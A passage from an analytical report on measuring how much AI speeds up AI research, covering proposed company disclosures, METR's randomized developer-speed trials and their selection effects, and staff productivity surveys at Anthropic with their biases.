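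The fixed-proportions formula needs a share of pre-AI work time, which is a meaningful number as long as people remember what they used to do. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog therefore went a bit too far in concluding that "fraction of work done by AIs" is a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. But the share does get harder to estimate each year, and a task list frozen in 2023 would by now leave out much of what determines the pace of research. A practical compromise is to use the current task list and record, for each task, whether anyone would have done it without AI and how long it would have taken.

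### When a supervised task counts as automated

At level 4, a person still supervises the work and approves the result. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by September it had reached its milestone of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Here too, people set the priorities and judge the results.

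The best way for a takeoff model to treat such work is to measure the human time that remains. If a task used to take ten hours and now takes one hour of instructions and review, AI has automated 90% of it, whatever its level. Epoch AI's way of building its task list leads to the same answer, because it splits a task when AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. Writing code and reviewing it then become separate tasks, and AI has taken over the writing.

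Anthropic's own tests suggest that the remaining human supervision still adds a good deal. The company took 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would do next. A Claude judge, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the suggestion of Mythos Preview, the best model at the time, in 64% of cases. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

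In May 2026, Claude succeeded without needing corrections in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks, as judged by another Claude. That rate had risen 50 percentage points in six months. But staff chose which tasks to give Claude, and those tasks differ from the ones they kept for themselves, which creates a selection effect. The success rate on all open-ended tasks is probably lower, so a modeller shouldn't multiply the 76% by the share of research that is open-ended.

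Even a short review can delay a project if reviewers are busy. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as staff produced more code. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google, also saw work shift from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff at Anthropic would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. Suppose the ten-hour task above waits two days for its one-hour review. The automated fraction is still 90%, but the project may be no further ahead than if someone had done the task by hand.

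Companies can relieve the bottleneck by reviewing less. The measured fraction would then rise at once, but the resulting mistakes might take months to appear. Companies can also have AI do some of the reviewing. Anthropic ran an automated reviewer over its past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website claude.ai. Human reviewers had missed those bugs, so the tool would improve on human review alone. The test didn't measure how many of the bugs that people catch the tool would miss, so it doesn't show whether the tool could replace human reviewers.

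### What a usable disclosure would contain

None of the published figures can go straight into a takeoff model. A company that wanted its figures to be usable would need to provide:

- the date, the teams and the job roles that the figure covers, with pure research separate from product work and support
- the unit of counting, and the time each kind of task took before AI
- the human time that each kind of task takes now, including instructions, review and repairs
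- the share of AI's output that staff later discard or redo
- which tasks people would not have done without AI
- how often human reviewers agree with the automated grader, if there is one

How long tasks take now is the most important data that companies could start collecting immediately. Chan and colleagues recommend that outside organisations develop time-tracking software for this purpose. OpenAI has moved in this direction with its November 2026 update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which covers how researchers spend their time and compares the use of agents with labor costs. How long tasks took before AI is harder to recover, and companies will mostly have to rely on old project records and people's memories.

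Surveys can fill some of the gaps if companies design them well. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, recommended larger samples and more finely graded answers in the company's staff surveys. It also recommended gathering other kinds of evidence that might give earlier warning of progress.

Confidentiality will limit how much of this information reaches the public. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern because a detailed account of which research tasks AI does well would help competitors. But the redactions leave outside modellers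 with METR's conclusions and little of the data behind them.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could then publish totals for the whole industry. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could check the task list and the grader without publishing either. For each automation level, they would need to release only the hours the work took before AI and the human hours it takes now. A modeller could then use measured savings instead of invented ones in the calculation above, which put the gain in staff output anywhere from 1.4 to 2.2 times.

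## Running and reading randomized trials of developer speed

Company records can show how long a task took with AI, but not how long it would have taken without it. A randomized trial can estimate the time without AI. Researchers list tasks, randomly choose which ones people may use AI for, and compare the average times of the two groups. With enough tasks, random assignment splits the hard ones fairly evenly between the groups, so any large difference in time probably comes from AI.

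METR has run two randomized trials of developer speed. In the first, run in early 2025, experienced developers took longer when they could use AI. In the second, which began that August, developers seemed to take somewhat less time when they could use AI, but METR considers the data unreliable.

### How the 2025 trial worked

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial had five steps:

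1. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix or features to add. METR asked for tasks of at most two hours, so developers split up longer ones.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip then allowed or forbade AI for that task. If it allowed AI, the developer could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet.
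4. Developers did the tasks in whatever order they liked, usually while recording their screens. They submitted the finished code to the project, where another developer typically reviewed it.
5. They reported how much time they had spent on each task before and after the review.

Developers chose and described the tasks before randomization, so AI couldn't affect which tasks METR counted. Some earlier studies instead counted lines of code or code changes. Those counts can rise when AI writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces.

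The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR analysed the times with a regression:

log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here "AI" is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and the forecast stands in for the difficulty of the task. Then e^b is the ratio of the time with AI to the time without it, for tasks that developers expected to be equally hard.

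By chance, the tasks in the AI group were slightly harder. Developers had forecast that they would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other tasks. Comparing average times directly gives a 34% increase in time with AI, but the regression, which adjusts for difficulty, gives 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

### What developers believed

The developers expected AI to save them time, and after the trial they still thought it had. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. The table converts each figure into a task speedup.

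| Estimate | Change in task time with AI | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured result | +19% (2% to 39%) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |

The developers' final estimate was about 1.5 times the measured speedup. They misjudged the effect of AI but were reasonably good at judging time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

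One possible reason is that people notice effort more than time. Some participants told METR that working with AI felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports a similar pattern on much simpler tasks. AI reduced mental effort on 17 of 24 tasks but made people slower on five, including naming the color made by mixing black and white.

The gap is a good reason to distrust self-reported speedups, but a modeller shouldn't divide every such report by 1.5. That factor comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools, and it may shrink when the effect of AI is larger. Someone who finishes a twenty-hour job in two hours could misjudge how much time AI saved but is unlikely to be wrong that it saved time.

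### Why AI might have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that the developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it when it didn't help. Another was that they knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and the slowdown was larger on tasks where they rated themselves as experts. The projects were also large and complex, and working on them required unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked, such as which odd-looking lines had to stay for compatibility with older software.

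The fifth reason was unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it had written, and another 4% waiting for it. These explanations are tentative because the trial was too small to compare subgroups precisely.

One participant, the maintainer of a browser engine written in JavaScript, later described doing 19 tasks over about a month of weekends, nine of them with AI allowed. One of those nine, writing a large number of tests for known bugs, was forecast to take an hour but took more than four. The AI ignored the conventions of neighbouring files, so the maintainer had to keep checking its work and rewriting the instructions. After producing several good tests in a row, it would go wrong in strange ways and need a restart. The maintainer found this more engaging than writing similar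 tests by hand, but didn't think it was faster.

The maintainer also misjudged tasks done without AI. A bug fix forecast to take 20 minutes took six. Such errors are common enough that a single developer's experience is weak evidence of the average effect, and the maintainer trusted the statistics more than a personal tally.

### Objections to the result

The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the rest, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. This is evidence against many readers' suspicion that the developers were slower because they didn't know how to use the tools. The one developer with more than 50 hours of use worked faster with AI. That might reflect skill with the tool or a loss of skill at working without it, but one developer is too few to tell. The browser engine's maintainer was also new to this way of working, but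 doubted that inexperience mattered much, because the tools weren't hard to learn.

Hourly pay gave developers no reason to hurry, but the pay was the same with and without AI, so it would bias the comparison only if it affected one group of tasks more than the other. Paying a bonus for each finished task could have led developers to split tasks or lower their standards.

Developers might also have done more work on the tasks where they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time on those tasks, although the difference wasn't statistically significant and longer code isn't necessarily more useful. But the developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others, and they should have slowed down more if extra work explained the slowdown.

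METR checked several other weaknesses in the data:

- Developers reported their own times. On tasks with usable screen recordings, the recordings gave a slowdown of 25% and the reports gave 24%.
- Some developers left tasks unfinished. Among those who finished everything, the slowdown was 21%.
- About 12% of tasks had no review by the end of the trial, so METR had to fill in the time spent after review. Extreme assumptions about these tasks moved the result only to 14% or 23%.

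The slowdown is therefore probably real for these developers and tasks, but whether it applies to other developers and tasks is less clear. The confidence interval treats the 246 tasks as independent, although they came from only 16 people, and a different 16 might have produced a different result. The setting was also unusually hard for AI. METR says the result is consistent with large speedups on new projects or in unfamiliar code. Staff at AI companies work on large codebases that they know well, but they also write a lot of short-lived code for experiments, where AI is probably more useful.

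The trial's most important limitation for a forecaster today is its age. It measured early-2025 tools, and developers did most of the tasks in February and March of that year. The 19% slowdown is too old to use as a starting value for a model that begins in late 2026. The evidence about self-reports is less dated because it concerns people's judgment as well as the tools.

### The second trial

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial covered 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a more varied set of projects, some small or new. As before, developers described each task before METR randomized it.

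| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both intervals are consistent with AI having no effect or slowing people down. If the central estimates are right, the returning developers' task speedup rose from about 0.84 to 1.22, a factor of 1.45. But the earlier figure covers all 16 original developers, and the ten who returned may not be typical of them. The intervals for the two trials also overlap slightly.

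METR (2026) thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these figures suggest. The main problem with the figures is selection. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

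The first trial already had some of this selection. A participant who works on an internet forum's code later said that he hadn't submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects because they were hard to describe as neat tasks.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on a task hard to define. Suppose a developer gives an agent a task that would take an hour by hand. The agent works for 50 minutes while the developer does something else, and the developer then spends 10 minutes checking the result. Recording the full hour gives no speedup, while recording only the developer's 10 minutes gives a speedup of 6.

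The table shows which way each problem is likely to push the estimated speedup.

| Problem | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Developers who expect most from AI refuse to take part | Too low |
| Developers hold back tasks where they expect AI to help most | Too low |
| Lower pay makes refusals more common | Probably too low |
| Developers abandon tasks when they can't use AI | Too low if they abandon the longest ones |
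| Developers run several agents at once | Too low if they count waiting time as work |
| Developers switch to kinds of task that suit AI | Too high as a measure of value |
| The quality of the finished work differs | Either direction |

### How large the selection effects could be

The effect of missing tasks depends mainly on how much of developers' time they used to take. Suppose developers held back tasks that used to take 20% of their time, and AI makes these tasks 10 times faster. If the tasks in the trial have a speedup of 1.04, the fixed-proportions formula gives an overall speedup of about 1.27. Even if AI did the missing tasks instantly, the overall speedup would be only 1.30. If the missing tasks used to take 40% of the time, a tenfold speedup on them would raise the overall speedup to about 1.62.

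This assumes that developers know where AI helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tested this with METR's public data. Across the whole sample, AI reduced task time by 6%. On tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, it reduced time by 12%, compared with 5% on the rest. AI therefore helped more where developers expected it to, but the difference was small. If the missing tasks follow the same pattern, leaving them out matters less than the developers' comments suggest.

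The effect also varied between people. TFD estimated that the developer who gained most took 25% less time, a task speedup of 1.33. TFD then roughly corrected for selection by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the high end of the sample. This gave a 20% reduction in time, or a speedup of 1.25.

TFD presents that figure as an illustration, and it could be too high or too low. METR thinks the selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, so the assumption that half are missing may be too high. But the people who refused to take part could have gained far more than anyone who agreed. No reanalysis can rule this out, because the data contain nothing about them.

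Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound for today's coding speedup, 1.04, matches the central estimate for new developers. Given random error alone, the true speedup for that group could be lower, since the interval extends down to 0.92. 1.04 is still a reasonable lower bound for late 2026, because the selection effects mostly make the estimate too low and the tools have improved a great deal since the trial.

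### Other ways to run a trial

The table compares six other methods that METR is considering. The last row comes from an essay, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, which proposes comparing successive AI models with each other rather than comparing AI with no AI.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trial, possibly with higher pay | Fewer people refuse or hold tasks back | Covers little of normal work |
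| Same fixed tasks for everyone | Nobody can choose tasks that suit AI | Tasks may not resemble real work |
| Each person uses AI for everything or nothing | People have less reason to hold back particular tasks | More people may refuse, and a precise result needs a larger sample |
| Records of normal AI use | Nobody has to give up AI | Someone must estimate the time without AI |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and can ask about value | People misjudge their own speedup |
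| Tests of AI working alone | No human volunteers needed for each new model | Doesn't measure how people work with AI |
| Current model against the next one | Nobody has to work without AI | Measures only the gain since the last model |

Trials have long used fixed tasks, and the results have usually favored AI. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier trials that found gains of 21% and 56%. In the second, developers wrote a very basic web server, a task that probably resembled many examples in the AI's training data. A new trial could use more realistic tasks, but outsiders would need time to learn the project, and AI may be especially useful while they do.

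A more recent fixed-task trial also shows how hard it has become to arrange a comparison without AI. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. One group used an agent that edited their code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, partly because the researchers expected students to cheat under a full AI ban. The agent users finished faster and more accurately, but they did much worse on questions about their own code, and their advantage largely disappeared when they had to extend that code without the agent.

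Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) likewise reports that in a randomized trial of 52 developers, those who used AI had lower comprehension scores, except when they used it for explanations. A trial that measures only the time taken to finish a task leaves out any time people lose later because they don't understand the code.

Randomizing people instead of tasks would avoid some of the problems in METR's second trial, but it would add noise because some developers are much faster than others, with or without AI. In METR's design, these differences largely cancel out because each developer does some tasks with AI allowed and some without. A trial that randomized 57 people might yield very little information.

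Records of normal use avoid the refusals. METR analyzed 5,305 records of work by seven of its staff with Claude Code, a coding agent, in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, and METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the true gains. The person with the largest saving ran an average of more than two main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running more agents may not have caused the saving, but METR suggests that future trials let people work on several tasks at once or assign larger tasks that suit several agents.

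Economists can also compare companies that adopt AI at different times. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) does this with data from 718 firms. Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. With agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A trial that times individual tasks would miss most of this effect if the extra work falls on reviewers. The method's weakness is that firms choose when to adopt AI, and may do so when their output is about to change for other reasons.

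A trial comparing the current model with the next one could be fairly cheap. The essay puts the cost at about $10,000 per model for 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI. Multiplying the gains from successive models (four gains of 1.2 make about 2.1) wouldn't give the speedup on any one set of tasks, because people take up different tasks as models improve and each gain would apply to a different set. Such trials would also favor checkable tasks, as capability tests do, so the gains could look too large.

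Some difficulties affect nearly every trial design. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running trials of how AI affects human performance. The researchers described AI systems that changed during a study, participants whose skill with AI varied and kept changing, and control groups that were hard to keep away from AI. Suggested remedies include using a fixed version of the AI system, using standard sets of tasks, and introducing AI to different groups at different times. Fixing the version makes a result easier to interpret, but the result goes out of date sooner.

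The short, well-paid trial looks most useful for setting a starting value today, provided that participants can run several agents and the tasks come from AI research. It would still be expensive, because the people whose speedup matters most also lose the most by working without AI.

### Trials on AI research tasks

No one appears to have published such a trial as of early December 2026. METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research updates, includes no newer developer trial up to 16 November.

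The closest study is *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), in which 12 applied AI researchers worked in three teams. Each team had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with any of several AI tools. Participants found AI useful for reviewing literature, refining ideas and carrying out plans they had already specified, but they found its output hard to check and combine before the deadline. No group worked without AI, so the study can't measure a speedup, and the 100-minute limit made checking harder than in a normal project.

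Software trials are therefore the best randomized evidence available for AI research, but they cover coding better than other parts of the research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results.

### What a trial measures

Even a trial without selection effects measures only the task speedup for its sampled tasks, participants and tools. The choice of tasks can change the result a great deal. METR gives a more extreme version of its example of the engineer who splits the day between documents and pull requests, in which AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one. A trial on the old mix of work would find a speedup of 1.67, and a trial on the new mix would find 3, while the value uplift is 2.24.

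METR's first trial probably came closer to measuring the old mix of tasks, because most of the tasks were ordinary work on the developers' projects and few of the developers had used AI agents much before. It is less clear which mix the second trial measured, because developers had begun to take on new kinds of work with AI but also kept some of the tasks where they expected it to help most out of the trial.

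We also can't infer from a task speedup how much work AI has automated. An 18% reduction in time could mean that AI does 18% of the work by itself, or that it halves the time needed for 36% of it. A task speedup is different from a progress multiplier, too. If coding used to take half of all research time, an 18% reduction in coding time (a speedup of 1.22) gives a labor uplift of 1.10. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, that becomes a progress multiplier of about 1.05.

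## Asking lab staff and engineers how much AI helps

No AI company appears to have published a randomized trial of its own researchers, so the most direct evidence of how much AI helps them comes from surveys. Surveys are cheap and can cover planning and analysis as well as coding. They can also cover models that outsiders can't use. But the average multipliers from different surveys range from about 1.2 to 4, and much of that variation comes from how the question is worded.

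### What each wording measures

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. It asked about value uplift in three ways and about task speedup in one way.

| What the respondent estimates | What the answer measures |
|---|---|
| Months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's | Value uplift, in time |
| Copies of themselves, without AI, that their team would need to hire to replace them | Value uplift, in people |
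| Fraction of the value they would have delivered without AI | Value uplift, as one divided by the answer |
| How much longer their tasks would have taken without AI | Task speedup |

Someone whose value uplift is 2 should answer "two" to the question about months and "one half" to the question about the fraction. METR designed these questions to agree, but respondents' answers differed noticeably between them. METR also expected people to name more copies than months, because several people sharing a job have to coordinate. The answers didn't clearly show this, so respondents probably weren't working out the exact quantity each question asked for. The medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2, which makes the gain above 1 two and a half times as large at the top as at the bottom.

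METR had expected the median speed change of 3 to exceed the value figures by even more. It gives the example of academics who use AI to make small websites. Suppose one of them spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't help with the other 36 hours. The week's tasks would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the speedup is 3.9. But without AI, the academic would have spent those four hours on something else. The value uplift is 1 if the website is worth as much as four hours of ordinary work, and 1.2 if it is worth as much as twelve.

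METR guesses that Anthropic's staff, when asked about productivity, may think of how long their current tasks would take without AI. If so, their answers are closer to the 3.9 in this example than to the 1.2.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research prefers to ask how many times faster everyone at a company would have to work, without AI, for the company to be exactly as productive as it is now. The answer is a serial labor uplift, which can go directly into his formula for algorithmic progress. But the question is hard to answer on the spot, and someone who hasn't thought about it before may just report how much faster coding feels.

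### Who answered METR's survey

The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had been programming for 12 years but had used coding agents for 7 months. METR found them mainly through its staff's professional contacts, GitHub, university directories, and X, and paid about 70% of them.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, although the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. People who reply may have thought more about AI than others, or hold unusual views on it. If the 2% who replied had an average uplift of 2 and everyone else had 1.3, the average for everyone METR emailed would be 1.31, and METR couldn't detect the difference from the answers alone.

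METR checked the 359 responses for signs of carelessness, such as shares of working time that added up to 150% or more, or value answers that conflicted on whether AI helped at all. It gave points for each problem and removed the 10 worst responses. About a third of the responses had no problems. Most of the main results didn't depend on how strict the filter was, but the median speed change did somewhat, so the figure of 3 is less reliable than the value figures.

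The three value measures correlated moderately with each other. This is some evidence that people took the questions seriously, but it doesn't show that their answers were accurate, because someone who overestimates how much AI helps will probably do so in every answer.

METR looked more closely at the seven people who gave at least two value answers of 10 or more. It could see public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the change. Two others described AI agents doing things that METR found hard to believe. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspects the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the other two. None of the seven clearly supports a tenfold value uplift, though such extreme answers have little effect on a median.

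METR's own staff gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group METR examined. They knew about the earlier trial in which developers overestimated how much AI helped them, and METR leans towards thinking this made their estimates more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may speed up their work less than it does other groups' work. Their low estimates are compatible with the large time savings METR calculated from seven staff members' coding-agent records if people use agents for only part of their work or for tasks that matter little.

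METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep them for that month. This is consistent with a substantial value uplift, but METR considers it weak evidence. Employers receive most of the benefit of a faster worker, so an employee has little reason to pay for it. The answers also varied widely, and some people offered more than their whole salary. METR had Claude estimate the salaries from each person's employer and location.

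### Surveys inside AI companies

Surveys of AI companies' staff have been smaller than METR's and give less detail about their questions. The table lists those with published figures for speed or output.

| Date | Respondents | Quantity | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to March 2025 | Five current or former researchers at leading AI companies | Pace of algorithmic progress | 1.05 to 2, median 1.2 |
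| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic | Own productivity | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| February 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff using Claude Opus 4.6 | Own productivity | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff using Mythos Preview | Own output compared with no AI | Median about 4 |

The *AI 2027* forecasters ran the earliest of these surveys, starting with four researchers in late 2024, whose answers they summarised as a company-wide speedup of 1.1 to 1.2. They asked about the progress multiplier, so the answers should be lower than those in the other rows. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, a multiplier of 1.2 corresponds to a labor uplift of about 1.4.

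The forecasters thought even these answers were too high, because at least two respondents seemed to confuse faster labor with faster progress. They initially used a multiplier of 1.05 for December 2024. Their multiplier was also lower because they used a more recent baseline than the survey, which had asked for a comparison with a world without AI newer than 2022.

Anthropic published the next two sets of answers in its system cards, the reports of test results that accompany its models. (An earlier Anthropic survey, from when Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were its most capable models, mainly covered how staff used and delegated to AI.) For Opus 4.6, the answers ranged from 1.3 to 8. If only one person answered 8, excluding that answer would lower the mean from 2.5 to 2.2. With so few respondents, the median is safer than the mean.

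Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much lower figure in a podcast interview that month. He estimated that coding models gave a total speedup of 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. If he meant the pace of research as a whole, this corresponds to a labor uplift of 1.3 to 1.4. The staff median of 2 would multiply the pace of research by 1.46, so the difference between labor and progress explains only part of the gap.

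### The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview

The March 2026 poll is the largest of these surveys and produced the highest average. Anthropic reports that the median respondent estimated that they produced around 4 times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI models. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic calls the same kind of gain "productivity uplift" and gives a geometric mean of about 4, with a wide spread of answers. Anthropic says it takes this figure seriously and that the figure matches its experience of the model.

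It is hard to know what the figure measures, because output, productivity and value can differ. Greenblatt thinks a true fourfold serial labor uplift is very unlikely. He guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift was 1.55 for Anthropic's work overall and 1.75 for research engineering, and he expected well-informed Anthropic employees to answer closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he came to believe the fourfold figure was right, his median time until the Automated Coder would fall from about four years to 1.3.

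Anthropic's system card puts the overall progress multiplier below 2, rather than at 4, because promising ideas still need large amounts of computing power to test. Using his formula, Greenblatt calculates that a fourfold serial uplift would make algorithmic progress about 2.15 times faster and AI progress as a whole about 1.75 times faster.

Anthropic and Greenblatt disagree about how much uplift would double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimates that it would take roughly ten times the uplift of 4 observed in its survey, whereas Greenblatt's formula requires a serial uplift of only about 5.3. Taken literally, Anthropic's estimate means that progress doubles when labor is multiplied by 40. In a simple power law, that implies a labor exponent of 0.19, so an uplift of 4 would speed up progress by only 30%. Either Anthropic believes that computing power limits research far more than public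 models assume, or the uplift in its survey isn't a labor uplift in Greenblatt's sense. The second explanation seems more likely, because respondents had little reason to separate the speed of their current tasks from the value of their work.

Anthropic also followed up several early claims by staff that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. In each case the contribution was real, but smaller than people first thought or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic looked only at positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody reported. Still, METR's review of its seven highest answers had a similar result, and both suggest that very large gains often turn out to be smaller than they first seemed when someone examines the work.

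The later system card for Claude Mythos 5 is less specific. In it, Anthropic says that its internal measures, including productivity estimates, fall well short of showing a sustained doubling of progress due to AI, and that the gains are mainly in engineering rather than research judgment. Anthropic has published some of these measures in an article about AI that helps to improve itself, but says that competition makes it difficult to be fully open about them.

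### Asking whether AI could replace a researcher

Anthropic also surveyed staff for its February 2026 risk report, asking 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. This question is closer to the automated task fraction than to a speedup, because a replacement has to do the whole job. Anthropic relied mainly on the answers to argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

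In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers accept that conclusion but think the survey provides little support for it. They relied instead on outside evidence, including METR's own tests and the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 publicly for months without credible reports of such automation. They identify several problems with the survey:

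- **Coarse answers.** The lowest option was a chance below 50%, so someone who believed the chance was 1% and someone who believed it was 49% had to give the same answer.
- **Leading wording.** The survey told staff that it was a main input to a safety decision. A label on the key table mentioned capabilities that "we don't expect to see".
- **Selective follow-up.** Five people initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. It didn't do the same for people who gave the lowest answer.
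- **Poor calibration.** METR's trials make it doubt people's judgments of how AI affects their work. It is especially doubtful about guesses at what better software could get out of a model that people have barely used.

Anthropic followed up only on the high answers. It found that some respondents had been thinking of an easier threshold, and others became more pessimistic when they reconsidered. But if staff misread the question in both directions, this approach corrects only the mistakes that make the model look more capable. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five employees, though it received only summaries of the conversations. One employee never directly answered the question, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting that person as a "no".

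A survey that asks whether AI could replace a researcher wouldn't measure how much AI speeds up research, even if every answer were accurate. METR points out that AI could do all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction. That AI wouldn't count as a replacement for a researcher, but progress could still become much faster.

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview and didn't follow up with any of them. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. That is about the same share as the five in 16 who initially gave a higher answer for Opus 4.6, although the median productivity estimate doubled between the two models. The samples are too small to conclude much, but a modeller shouldn't assume that a higher reported speedup means a higher automated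 fraction.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 later gave more detail on how staff viewed Mythos Preview. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the newsletter writer thezvi points out that many more people expected abilities to arrive within three months than thought the model already had them, and METR trusts this kind of guess least.

### Whether trends survive biased answers

Some forecasters hope to use surveys to measure how fast AI's contribution is growing, even if the surveys overstate its size. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's surveys show coding speedups rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months.

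Suppose people always overstate the gain by the same factor b:

reported speedup − 1 = b × (true speedup − 1)

If both reported gains are off by the same factor b, dividing the last by the first cancels b, so the doubling time is correct even though the levels are wrong. The table shows what the same two survey results would mean with other kinds of error.

| Error in the reported figures | True speedup at the start | True speedup at the end | Doubling time of the gain |
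|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 4.00 | 2.0 months |
| Gain overstated fourfold throughout | 1.06 | 1.75 | 2.0 months |
| 0.15 added to every speedup | 1.10 | 3.85 | 1.4 months |
| 0.41 added to every speedup | 0.84 | 3.59 | Undefined |
| Gain correct at first, overstated fourfold at the end | 1.25 | 1.75 | 4.4 months |

A constant added error makes growth look slower than it is, because it inflates a small early gain proportionally more than a large later one. If the error is large enough, the true starting value is below 1, so there is no initial gain to double and the trend can't be extrapolated this way.

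The added error of 0.41 is the gap between the believed and measured speedups in METR's first trial (1.25 and 0.84). A purely proportional bias, which multiplies the real gain by a constant, can't explain that gap because AI actually slowed participants down. Anthropic's staff had newer tools and did different work, so they may not have made the same error. Still, it isn't safe to assume a purely proportional bias when gains are small, though the assumption is probably more reasonable once AI clearly helps.

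An error that grows is a bigger worry for a forecaster, because it makes progress look faster than it is. An error could grow for several reasons. As people take up more tasks they would never have done by hand, the difference between speed and value increases. Their memory of working without AI also fades. People who have just received a new model tend to think about the work it sped up before they notice what now slows them down. Many respondents to the poll on Mythos Preview may have been at that stage, because it took place in March, before Anthropic announced the model in April.

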